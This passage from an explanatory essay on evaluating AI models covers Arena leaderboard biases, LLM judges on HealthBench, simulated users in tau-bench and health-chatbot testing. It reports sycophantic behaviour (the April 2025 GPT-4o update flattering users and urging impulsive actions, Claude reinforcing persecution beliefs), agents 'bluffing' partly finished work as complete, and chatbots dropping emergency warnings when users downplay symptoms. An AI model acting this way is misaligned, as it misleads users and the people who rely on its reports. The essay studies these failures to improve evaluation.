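Suppose, for illustration, that $\gamma$ were 150 points. A reply twice as long as its rival would have $z = 1/3$ and gain 50 points, so it would win about 57% of the time if the two models were otherwise equal. Those 50 points are more than the gap between first and 22nd place in November 2026.

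Length was the most important of the four features. With the correction, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 rose substantially. Arena's researchers later extended the correction to emojis and emotional tone, as Chen, Chiang and colleagues describe in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*.

Not all of this should be treated as bias. Headings can make a long answer easier to use, and showing the reasoning makes a reply longer. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge that their data can't separate length from the quality that comes with it, so the correction may lower some models' scores for being thorough. They propose randomized trials to separate the two.

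*Style Over Substance* (2025) found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Replacing the overall score with separate ratings for qualities such as accuracy made LLM judges better, but it didn't significantly improve ordinary people's ratings. Perhaps, as in Steyvers and colleagues' study, people were failing to notice the errors more than forgiving them.

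Arena has since compared its votes with factual accuracy. In July 2026, it reported results from AI agents that had searched the web to check over two million claims in replies on its site. In the main text ranking, 87% of the claims were true. Replies averaged five checkable claims each, so there were about two false claims for every three replies. Across models, factual accuracy had only a weak positive correlation with human preference, and most of the top models lost points as Arena gave accuracy more weight.

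This seems to contradict Schaeffer and colleagues, but they compared models of different sizes. A 70-billion-parameter model is both more accurate and more pleasant to use than the 7-billion-parameter version. Among models that already write fluently, users can more easily prefer a less accurate one.

Arena now offers an optional ranking in which factual accuracy counts for 25% and votes count for the rest. A model that refuses to say anything informative makes no false claims, so it could score well on accuracy alone, but voters easily notice that failure.

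### The dispute over the leaderboard

Companies gain publicity from a high rank, so they have a reason to try to influence the votes as well as improve the model. They could test many variants on the platform and publish only the score of the one they chose to release. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025.

Even if all the variants were equally good, picking the highest scorer would inflate the rating, because scores vary by chance. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a vision model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. With independent errors of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

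Arena replied that the two scores were within their margins of error, so they didn't show a real difference. That is true, but the advantage comes from picking the highest of several scores that differ by chance. Arena also rejected the larger gains in the paper's simulation, whose authors had chosen the spread of the variants' scores. The paper gives the gain as about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 for twenty in another. Arena estimated that a company testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes would gain about 11 points, and that the gain would fade as new votes came in after the release.

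Arena is probably right about the size of the effect once a model has many votes. But 11 points would have lifted a model from seventh place to third in the November 2026 standings. Rankings also get the most attention in launch week, before the new votes arrive. Arena said that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, which deals with much of the problem.

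The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the platform's data, which they could use to train models to win on it. In an experiment, more training on such data raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena answers that any developer may test variants, and that the experiment used a separate set of 500 prompts, judged by an LLM instead of human voters. Both sides have a stake in the ranking, since Arena is a business and several of the critics work for Cohere, which enters its own models.

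Arena also argues that private testing helps companies find their best model, which is good for everyone. This holds only if the model that wins votes is the one that serves users best, and Llama 4 gives reason to doubt that. Meta had entered an experimental version that differed from its public release. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, Arena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customized this version "to optimize for human preference".

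By late 2026, the ranking had also become crowded at the top. Only two points separated seventh place from tenth. Claude Fable 5.2 had the same score as Claude Opus 4.6, a much older model, although Fable 5.2 had the best published result on FrontierCode. Ratings can only reveal differences that visitors' prompts bring out and that visitors notice. For example, a request for a birthday poem won't show which model writes better software.

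For agents, Arena has largely given up paired votes. The ranking it launched in June 2026 assigned models to users' tasks at random and combined five signals:

- whether the user marked the task as a success
- whether the user's messages contained more praise or more complaints
- whether the agent fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out
- how quickly the agent recovered from a failed command
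- whether the agent tried to use a tool that didn't exist

Two of these signals measure recoverability, which a vote on a finished reply can't measure. Arena revised the signals in November 2026. The approach still has trouble with errors nobody notices. Arena found that agents sometimes presented partly finished jobs as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who believes the job is complete will mark the task as a success and may also praise the agent.

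### An update that users liked

The clearest case of ratings going wrong is an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

OpenAI thinks the combination weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping the model from telling people what they wanted to hear. An invented example shows how this can happen. Someone asks about putting their savings into a friend's restaurant. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and gets a thumbs-up from 60% of users. A flattering reply scores 0.7 and gets a thumbs-up from 75%. The total reward is

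$$\text{main score} + w \times \text{share of thumbs-up}.$$

If $w$ is 0.5, the candid reply scores higher, at 1.10 to 1.075. Once $w$ passes two thirds, the flattering reply scores higher, and at $w = 1$ it leads by 1.45 to 1.40. Training then repeats this choice over a huge number of prompts, without anyone having to decide that the model should flatter people.

The update passed nearly every check before release. It generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the users who tried it in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who talk with each new model said its behavior "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and none of them explicitly reported sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or the users' interests. OpenAI had discussed that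 risk before, but none of its release checks tested for it.

OpenAI had to choose between good numbers and its testers' vague unease, and it went with the numbers. The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use had made it clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

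OpenAI withdrew the model partly for flattering users, but also for validating their doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. This was especially dangerous because, as OpenAI says it came to realize, many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. In an earlier statement, which Willison quotes, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

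OpenAI then changed its release process. A problem with a model's behavior, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a release even when the A/B tests look good and nobody can measure it precisely. The company added tests for sycophancy, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned to let volunteers try some versions early. It also said it would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

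This account comes from OpenAI itself, about a week after the release, and includes no figures. The company calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It reported no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much that signal contributed. The case does show that standard tests and user ratings can both look good for a model that its developer withdraws within days.

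But user feedback was among the signals OpenAI was watching that weekend. An account of a whole troubling conversation contains far more information than a thumbs-up on one reply, though both are user feedback.

### Liking, benefit and endorsement

Ratings mix up at least three things. One is how much someone likes a reply when they read it. Another is how much good the reply does them later, which is closest to helpfulness as defined earlier. The third is whether they would endorse that kind of help on reflection if they knew what it did and how.

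The responses users like are often the ones that help them and that they would approve of on reflection, but not always. A student who gets the finished homework answer likes it but does worse in the exam. Someone who has a chatbot write every difficult message to their spouse may like the messages and even quarrel less, but on reflection not want a marriage that works that way.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A ranking based on those ratings would have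 favored the version that made people less willing to reconcile. However, the experiments measured what people intended to do, not what they did, and some participants may have been in the right.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic researchers Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in ordinary use. They analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might weaken people's own judgment. In some, Claude encouraged a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In others, it passed definitive moral judgment on someone who wasn't there, or wrote complete personal messages that users apparently sent word for word.

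Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they were more common in discussions of relationships and lifestyle. The overall problem became more common over time. Users also gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential for it.

Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for harm and didn't follow users to see what happened, so that last result doesn't prove that people reward harmful replies. People in distress may also be more grateful for any reply, or more inclined to leave a rating, than people who want help with a spreadsheet. But whatever the reason for the ratings, a company that trained on approval alone would push its model towards these conversations.

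Users can find it hard to judge a benefit even when it is only time saved and no flattery is involved. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,691 people in the United States. The tasks were short, such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you message.

In the first experiment, people could choose to use GPT-4o, and they did so on 47% of tasks. A separate group had said they would want it for only 33% of the same tasks. The second experiment compared one group's predicted times with another group's actual times.

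| | Without AI | With AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Measured | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted their unaided time well but thought using the AI would take half as long as it did. The measured time saving was small enough to be due to chance. On the easier version of each task, using the AI took 10 seconds longer than working alone. People spent most of their time with the AI writing the prompt, which took 48.7 seconds on average, and the rest waiting for and handling the reply.

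Experience with AI didn't correct the mistake. In the third experiment, people who had just done two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of the next ones, compared with 27.7% for people who had worked alone. Those who had used AI were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster.

These tasks all take under five minutes, and typing a request is a large part of the work, so the result is weak evidence about longer tasks such as drafting a contract. The 55.7 seconds was also a forecast by people who hadn't done the tasks, whereas users rate a tool after using it. METR's developers are better evidence that people misjudge a benefit they have just experienced, because they still believed AI had sped them up after it had slowed them down.

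People in the second experiment saved no time with AI, but they reported less mental effort, 1.74 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.36 without it, although they had expected a larger difference. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), a related experiment with 1,237 people, also found that AI saved effort but no time. Helpfulness includes saving effort as well as time, so a user who rates the AI highly after a task that took just as long isn't necessarily wrong. But the rating is misleading when someone else, such as an employer deciding what to buy, reads it as evidence of time saved.

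None of these studies included a question about what people would endorse on reflection, and OpenAI didn't ask users either when it withdrew its update. It relied on its Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave and discourages sycophancy. That was a reasonable basis for the decision, but it is the company's view of what is good for users, who may disagree with it and with one another. OpenAI acknowledged in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". A developer that overrode ratings whenever its own experts felt uneasy would avoid some flattery but would also sometimes remove things that users would still want after thinking it over, such as a warmer tone.

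## Can AI models do the grading or play the user?

Users' ratings went wrong partly because people reward replies that please them. Experts can instead list in advance what a good reply should contain, and an LLM judge can check thousands of replies against the list. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, works this way. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation.

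HealthBench grades only the model's next reply, so nobody answers if the model asks a question. To test a whole conversation cheaply, developers use simulated users.

### From a physician's criterion to a score

Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide on a UK government site to an open version of the test, illustrates the scoring with a 45-year-old woman who has type 2 diabetes. Her doctor wants her to start insulin, but she is scared of needles and worried about low blood sugar. The rubric has six criteria, two of them with negative points. A table in the guide applies the rubric to a hypothetical reply that covers most of the medicine but ignores her fear and makes up a clinical fact.

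| Criterion | Points | Does the reply meet it? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why doctors use insulin | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Explains how to monitor safety | 7 | Yes | 7 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | 6 | No | 0 |
| Recommends asking a professional about the dose | 4 | Yes | 4 |
| Makes up clinical information | −8 | Yes | −8 |
| Gives an overly complex explanation | −2 | No | 0 |

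The judge gets the conversation, the reply and one criterion at a time, and decides only whether the reply meets that criterion. If $w_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 when the reply meets it and 0 otherwise, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}.$$

The reply earns 8 of a possible 22 points, or 36%. Without the made-up fact, it would have earned 73%. The benchmark score is the average over all conversations, with a minimum of zero.

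A rubric can include qualities that an answer key leaves out. About 16% of HealthBench's criteria concern context awareness, which includes asking for missing information, and 8% concern the quality of communication. In the refund example, the model that asked where the user bought the ticket scored zero, but it could get full marks under a rubric. But HealthBench has no blockers like FrontierCode's, so points for good advice can outweigh the points lost for a dangerous sentence.

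In April 2026, OpenAI released a harder successor, HealthBench Professional, with 525 cases based on questions from clinicians. About a third come from doctors who were looking for the models' weaknesses, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, or 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians. Physicians who wrote their own replies, with unlimited time and internet access, scored 43.7. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 63.4 and Claude Fable 5 60.9, according to the AI software company Vellum. Both developers have released newer models since.

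These scores don't show that the models are better doctors. On the original HealthBench, physicians without AI scored 13%. Qualified doctors are unlikely to be that bad at giving advice, so the rubrics probably reward thorough written answers that doctors don't normally give. Physicians who could build on replies from April 2025 models scored 48%, while the models alone scored 49%.

Researchers have also adapted the method to other countries, since good advice depends on local guidelines and services. *ClinConsensus* has 2,500 Chinese cases with 30 criteria each. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) adapts HealthBench to Japan, with physicians reviewing and editing the criteria, but so far it covers only 80 cases.

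### Does the judge agree with doctors?

OpenAI checked its judge, GPT-4.1, against 60,896 physician verdicts on whether a reply met a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1's macro F1 was 0.709. Macro F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to identifying met and unmet criteria. The equal weighting matters because 77% of the physicians' verdicts were "met". A judge that approved everything would agree with the physicians 77% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.44.

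Physicians agreed with each other between 55% and 75% of the time, and GPT-4.1, acting as the judge, agreed with them about as often. But the physicians split on 22.5% of the cases, so their judgments aren't a very reliable standard.

Little of this disagreement comes from some physicians being stricter than others, since a physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The odds of physicians disagreeing were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, but real medical uncertainty made no difference. Disagreement was highest, at 30%, on criteria about seeking context. Even experts therefore find it hard to grade whether a response suits its context, although missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of that variation remains unexplained.

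A judge can also agree with physicians fairly well and still be too strict or too lenient. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a test based on Chinese online consultations, three LLM judges agreed with physicians about as well as with one another, but the physicians' scores averaged about 7 points higher. *MeditronFO* (2026) found that another judge, Gemma-4-31B, matched the physicians in OpenAI's data slightly better than those physicians matched one another. But it was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on detailed criteria, by an amount that depended on the type of criterion, so no single correction would make the two judges' scores comparable.

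The choice of judge can change a result considerably. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) cites a wellness benchmark on which a new judge moved the pass rates of three of four models by 9 to 22 percentage points. On HealthBench's hardest questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 2% in OpenAI's paper and 20.5% when Inspect Evals used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Inspect Evals ran only 250 questions, and other details of the set-up may have differed, so the judge may not account for the whole gap. Still, comparing two published scores without checking that they came from the same judge is risky.

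A judge may still do better with a rubric than without one. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), rubric scores had a correlation of 0.54 with human scores, compared with 0.26 for an LLM judge without a rubric. That comparison relied on only two physicians.

### Order, length and familiar style

*EvidenceAgentBench* lists position, verbosity and self-preference as known biases in LLM judges. A judge with position bias favors one of two replies because of where it appears, for example because it comes first. Evaluators can run each comparison twice, swapping the order, and count a win only if the same reply wins both times. HealthBench avoids the problem by grading each reply separately.

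A rubric doesn't remove verbosity bias, the preference for longer replies. Completeness accounts for 39% of HealthBench's criteria, so a reply that mentions everything will meet more of them than one that picks out what matters. The reply that listed eleven possible spreadsheet faults, with the real one ninth, could score very well. *InclusionMed* (2026) explains that HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length for this reason. Like Arena's style correction, this adjustment could also penalize a reply that needs to be long.

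Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own writing, is an obvious concern when an OpenAI model grades other OpenAI models. Asking whether a reply mentions a particular warning sign leaves less room for this bias than asking which of two replies is better. *ClinConsensus* goes further by using two judges from different families, GPT-5.1 and a Qwen model that physicians helped train. Human graders also vary. In one evaluation program that *EvidenceAgentBench* cites, two people scoring the same batches of replies differed by 0.79 standard deviations.

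### Errors that nobody wrote into the rubric

A fair judge can still miss an error if no criterion covers it. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens. They had a second model add one error to each reply written by OpenAI's o3 and leave the rest unchanged. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, missed drug interactions and invented studies. Twelve clinical reviewers checked 117 of the pairs of original and altered replies, and in 80.3% of their reviews they said the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

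Farrow and colleagues then scored the original and faulty versions with the rubrics of HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench. On all three benchmarks, the most common result was a tie. They gave each pair 1 if the original scored higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the faulty version scored higher, so guessing would average 0.5. HealthBench's rubrics averaged 0.599, roughly what you would get if the original won 30% of the time, lost 10% and tied 60%. HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question compared with HealthBench's eleven, was close to 0.5, so its scores are weak evidence that a model's replies contain no dangerous mistakes.

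Wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors the rubrics caught least often, though the reviewers agreed that such errors matter. In one example, a hundredfold overdose made no real difference to the score. A physician writing a rubric can specify the right dose of the expected drug, but can't list every drug a model might mention or every wrong number it might give. A general criterion such as "the reply is accurate" covers all of them, but the judge then has to rely on its own knowledge to spot the mistake. Farrow and colleagues saw the value of checking specific facts in a separate test, which used pairs of right and wrong answers that were hard to tell apart. When they removed the criteria that checked particular facts, the share of pairs that tied rose from 3.6% to 39%.

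Adding a criterion for each type of error helped the judge, which then caught 90.6% of invented evidence and 61.8% of treatment errors. But it often flagged real studies as invented, especially ones published after its training data ended. In practice, a rubric's author also wouldn't know which types of error to include.

Looking up each claim online is more promising, because nobody has to predict the error. Farrow and colleagues tried this on 380 pairs of replies that the rubric had scored equally, and it caught about 78% of the planted errors. It also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original replies. Nobody had checked whether those replies were correct, so some of these flags may have been justified. The method could help choose which replies a doctor should review, but it can't yet produce a trustworthy score.

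The planted errors may also differ from the mistakes models make on their own. The experiment shows that a rubric can miss serious errors, but it doesn't measure what share of real ones the rubric misses.

### A simulated customer

τ-bench, introduced in 2024, has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In each one, a language model plays a customer and gets written instructions, such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle within certain limits. The agent doesn't see these instructions. It has the company's policies and tools for reading and changing the company's records, and must find out what the customer wants by talking to them. Besides comparing the final records with the stored target, a program checks that the agent's messages contain any information the customer needed, as Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, describe. So τ-bench keeps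 an answer key for the outcome and uses the simulated user to produce the conversation.

τ²-bench, from 2025, adds telecom tasks in which the customer can act too. If a phone has no signal because it is in airplane mode, only the customer can switch that off. The simulated user therefore has tools of its own, and the agent has to talk the user through the repair. An agent that knows the solution but explains it badly can fail.

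A company also needs an agent to work for every customer who makes the same request. τ-bench's measure for this is pass^k, the chance that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed. An agent that succeeds on 80% of independent attempts has a pass^8 of $0.8^8$, or about 17%. To estimate it, evaluators run each task $n$ times, count the successes $c$, and average over the tasks:

$$\text{pass}^k = \text{average of } \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

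If three of four runs succeed, for example, both runs succeed in three of the six possible pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 is 50%.

Agents with the same average success rate can have very different values of pass^k, the chance of succeeding on all k attempts at a task. An agent that always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest has a pass^8 of 80%, while one with an 80% chance of success on every attempt has a pass^8 of about 17%. The first agent is easier to manage, since the company can send the tasks it fails to its staff. But the simulated user may word its messages differently each time, so an inconsistent result is not always the agent's fault.

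### Simulated patients did better than people

Bean and colleagues repeated the Oxford trial with language models in place of the participants, which allows a direct comparison. The model playing the patient got the case and the same two questions, consulted one of the three assistants, and then answered. The researchers ran this ten times for each combination of assistant and case, making 300 conversations.

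The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time. Real participants using the same assistants did so less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of the time, respectively. The simulated patients also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten or none of them chose the right course of action, whereas real people given the same case made different choices.

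The simulated results also barely predicted which cases people would find hard. When simulated patients did 10 points better on one case than another at choosing a course of action, real users did only 2 to 3 points better, depending on the assistant. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between simulated and real results. Each comparison covers only ten cases, so the estimates are imprecise, but a developer who relied on the simulation would have expected much better results than people got.

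Chang and colleagues tried to improve a simulated user by training GPT-4o on ChatBench's real conversations. They gave the model the question a participant had to answer and trained it to write that person's next message or choose their final answer, including any mistakes. They trained it on 60% of the questions and tested it on the other 40%. The table shows the correlation between real users' accuracy on the test questions and the accuracy predicted by each of three methods.

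| Method | Users of GPT-4o | Users of Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, free text | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Untrained simulated user | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Trained simulated user | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Training the simulated user helped a lot. Without training, it predicted people's results worse than testing the model alone did, because it rarely made the mistakes people make and accuracy was perfect on far too many questions. For Llama-3.1-8b, even the trained version predicted only slightly better than testing the model alone.

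The training conversations and the test came from the same study and used the same two assistants and the same kind of question. It is unclear whether the trained simulator would predict how well people do with a newer assistant, which is what a developer would most want from it.

### Easier customers, but not for every task

Two 2026 studies replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with people. In one, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 people to play the customer across all 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Most of the general-purpose models that played the customer made the tasks easier for the agent than people did.

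The conversations suggest why. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages as the customer were short, compared with 29% of people's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. A simulated customer might open with a full name, email address, order number and purchase date, while a person would just say they needed help with a return. People also complained ("This is ridiculous"), while simulated users tended to suggest another approach when something went wrong. In tests like SecondChance, a simulated customer may therefore be more patient about a mistake than a person would be.

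A simulated user states its problem fully because it is given the whole problem in clear words, while someone with a real problem may not know which details matter. Simulated users probably cooperate because developers train these models to be helpful and polite assistants. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did, but saying "I think I might want to return this" isn't the same as being confused. In the Oxford test, the model playing the patient presumably also had enough medical knowledge to recognize a good suggestion, which most of the participants couldn't do.

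Better models are not reliably better at playing users. Zhou and colleagues scored each simulated user from 0 to 100 on how closely its behavior, its ratings of the agent and the agent's success rate matched those seen with real people. The best scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. In a small trial, telling a model to behave more like a person made some features more human but lowered the overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

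Models also rated the agent higher than people did. GPT-5.1's ratings of its human-likeness were higher than people's by 55% of the length of the scale. People disagreed with τ-bench's automatic check too. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The check is sometimes right when people disagree with it, since a customer who is told that a refund is on its way can't see whether the agent entered it correctly. But the check can't distinguish an agent that did part of the job from one that did nothing.

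Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated users can make a task harder or easier for an agent than real people do. They chose 18 retail tasks on which the agent, GPT-4o, had success rates ranging from 0% to 100% with a simulated user. With participants in the United States, it succeeded on 30.8% of attempts at the tasks it had always failed in simulation, and on 39.0% of attempts at those where its simulated success rate was 60%.

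Part of the first result could be chance. The researchers sorted the tasks by only five simulated runs each, and a task with a true success rate of one in five will produce five straight failures about a third of the time. Chance explains the drop from 60% to 39% less convincingly. Across all difficulty levels, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with US participants and, by design, 50% with simulated users. These averages are close only because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out.

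The choice of simulated user also affected the results. On all 115 retail tasks, the same agent's success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did, a difference that could easily decide which of two agents looks better.

A single simulated user can also hide differences between groups of people. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Averaged across difficulty levels, the simulated results were off by 11.7 points for the White speakers and 20.3 points for the Black speakers. Among younger adults, the agent's success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria did not differ significantly from those in the United States.

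Participants in both studies were paid to follow written instructions, so they too probably knew what they wanted more clearly than ordinary customers do. The gap between simulated and real customers may therefore be larger than the studies found.

### Users who play down their symptoms

One way to make simulated users less cooperative is to write difficult behavior into their instructions. Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026) did this in *SIM-UT* for three WhatsApp health chatbots, which support people with diabetes in Kenya, hearing problems in South Africa and breathing problems in India. They gave each simulated user a persona, such as a Kenyan woman who mixes Swahili and English and can't afford the brown rice and oats that the chatbot recommends. Local experts compared the personas with samples of past conversations and asked for changes until they judged the personas representative.

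The simulated users revealed their symptoms gradually over up to ten exchanges and often played them down. The chatbots usually recognized an emergency at first but withdrew the warning when the user did so. In one test, a woman 18 weeks pregnant reported bleeding and later suggested that it was "just from sex" and had stopped. The chatbot replied that light spotting that stopped quickly was usually not a problem. In Kenya, the chatbots maintained their warnings in only two of nine such scenarios.

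User ratings would probably not reveal this fault, because someone who hopes to avoid the hospital will be glad to hear they don't need to go. A single-message test would not reveal it either, because the chatbot's first reply was right.

Some of the failures came from the software around the model. One chatbot raised an urgent concern about a new mother's blood pressure, and the system then ended the session because she replied politely. In another case, a user's message about voices telling her to harm her baby went to the main menu instead of a person. After the teams changed both the instructions and the software, the Kenyan chatbots held firm in every such scenario.

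That is a real improvement, but the scores come from scenarios the developers had used to find the faults. The researchers also added scenarios between rounds, so scores from different rounds aren't strictly comparable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both played the users and judged the conversations. In Kenya and South Africa, a single clinician set the correct level of urgency. The lead authors work for UserTrace, the company behind the tool.

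The local experts confirmed that the simulated users sounded right, but they didn't check whether the chatbots failed as often with real users as with simulated ones. ChatBench and the τ-bench studies made that comparison, which is needed to predict a failure rate.

### When to trust a simulated user

If a pregnant woman could plausibly write the simulated user's messages, a single conversation in which the chatbot withdraws its warning shows a fault that needs fixing, so SIM-UT's main finding doesn't depend on a failure rate. Finding such faults is the best use of simulated users. They can describe emergencies without putting anyone at risk, and developers can rerun the same scenarios after every update. Each round of SIM-UT took hours, while the researchers estimate that manual testing would have taken weeks or months. A test that finds no faults is much weaker evidence, because real users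 may do things the simulated users didn't try.

Simulated users can also distort comparisons between agents. If they raised every agent's success rate by 14 points, the ranking would still be right. But when the simulated customer volunteers everything in the first message, an agent that is good at asking for missing details gains little from that skill, so the test favors agents that don't ask. A ranking is more trustworthy when the agents differ mainly in how well they use their tools, and when it stays the same with several different simulated users. Even then, it could be wrong, because the simulated users may all be too cooperative.

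Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers compare agents on the full set of tasks with simulated users, then have people complete a smaller set that includes easy and hard tasks from every domain, and report whether the agents rank in the same order. Developers who use human conversations to improve the simulated user should set others aside to test it. They also need to repeat the human check for other kinds of work and other groups of users, because a simulated user that matches American shoppers may poorly represent a patient in Nairobi.

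## How can these qualities be measured with real users?

Zhou and colleagues recommend checking simulated results against people, but researchers must still decide what to measure and what to compare it with. A study of helpfulness, for example, needs some people who do the task without AI.

In a randomized trial, researchers choose at random who gets the AI. Any other differences between the groups, such as in skill or patience, are then due to chance, and researchers can calculate how large a difference chance alone could produce. Companies' A/B tests also assign users at random, but they usually compare a new version with an old one, so they can show that an update is an improvement without showing that either version helps.

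In a staged rollout, an organization gives a tool to some clinics, classes or teams now and to the rest later. Those still waiting serve as the comparison group. The organization should randomize the order, because if volunteers go first, the early group will contain the most enthusiastic people. The comparison ends when the last group gets the tool, which may be too soon to see a slow effect such as fading skills.

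Logs, the records a product keeps of how people use it, cover far more people than a trial and cost little to collect. But they have no data on people who worked without the AI, and they rarely include how things turned out.

| Quality | What to measure | How to get the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Quality of the result and total time spent, with and without the AI | Randomized trial or staged rollout |
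| Recoverability | Share of errors that people notice, time to repair one, and damage left at the end | Planted errors, or expert review of finished work |
| Contextual appropriateness | Differences in benefit between groups of users and between settings | The same trial in several groups or places |

Measurements of how long a task takes have to include the time users spend writing prompts, checking answers and fixing errors later. Researchers can count the errors users miss only if they know where the errors are. In a laboratory they can plant errors, but planting a wrong dose in a real clinic would be unethical, so experts there have to check the records for errors afterwards.

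The last row matters because the average may not match the result for any group. If a chatbot raises success by 10 points among native speakers but has no effect on an equal number of other users, the trial's average gain is 5 points. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) recommends defining the outcomes for each setting. It also notes that many organizations have no evaluation staff and rely on whatever tests are available.

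### The number of people a trial needs

Suppose 44% of people make the right medical decision without AI, roughly the level in the Oxford trial, and a developer hopes that a chatbot raises this to 49%. By convention, the trial should have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if the chatbot makes no difference, and an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting a real gain of that size. The number of people needed in each group is about

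$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}.$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The term in square brackets measures the random variation in a yes-or-no result. With success rates of $p_1$ = 0.44 and $p_2$ = 0.49, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4963 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 people per group and 3,120 in total.

Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, smaller gains take many more people to detect. A rise of 10 points takes about 390 people per group, but a rise of 2.5 points takes about 6,200. Detecting a 5-point difference in benefit between two equally large kinds of user takes about four times the original total, or 12,500 people. This is one reason why so few studies provide much evidence about contextual appropriateness.

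The Oxford trial paid each participant £2.25. At that rate, paying 3,120 people would cost about £7,000, before staff and recruitment fees. The model in the Kenyan trial described below cost about $0.04 per patient. At that price, rerunning a benchmark of 3,120 questions would cost about $125 and could finish overnight.

### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a supervised internship. Its AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to review the officer's notes during a visit, but the officer still makes every decision. A green mark means no concerns, yellow means optional advice, and red means the officer must read a warning before continuing.

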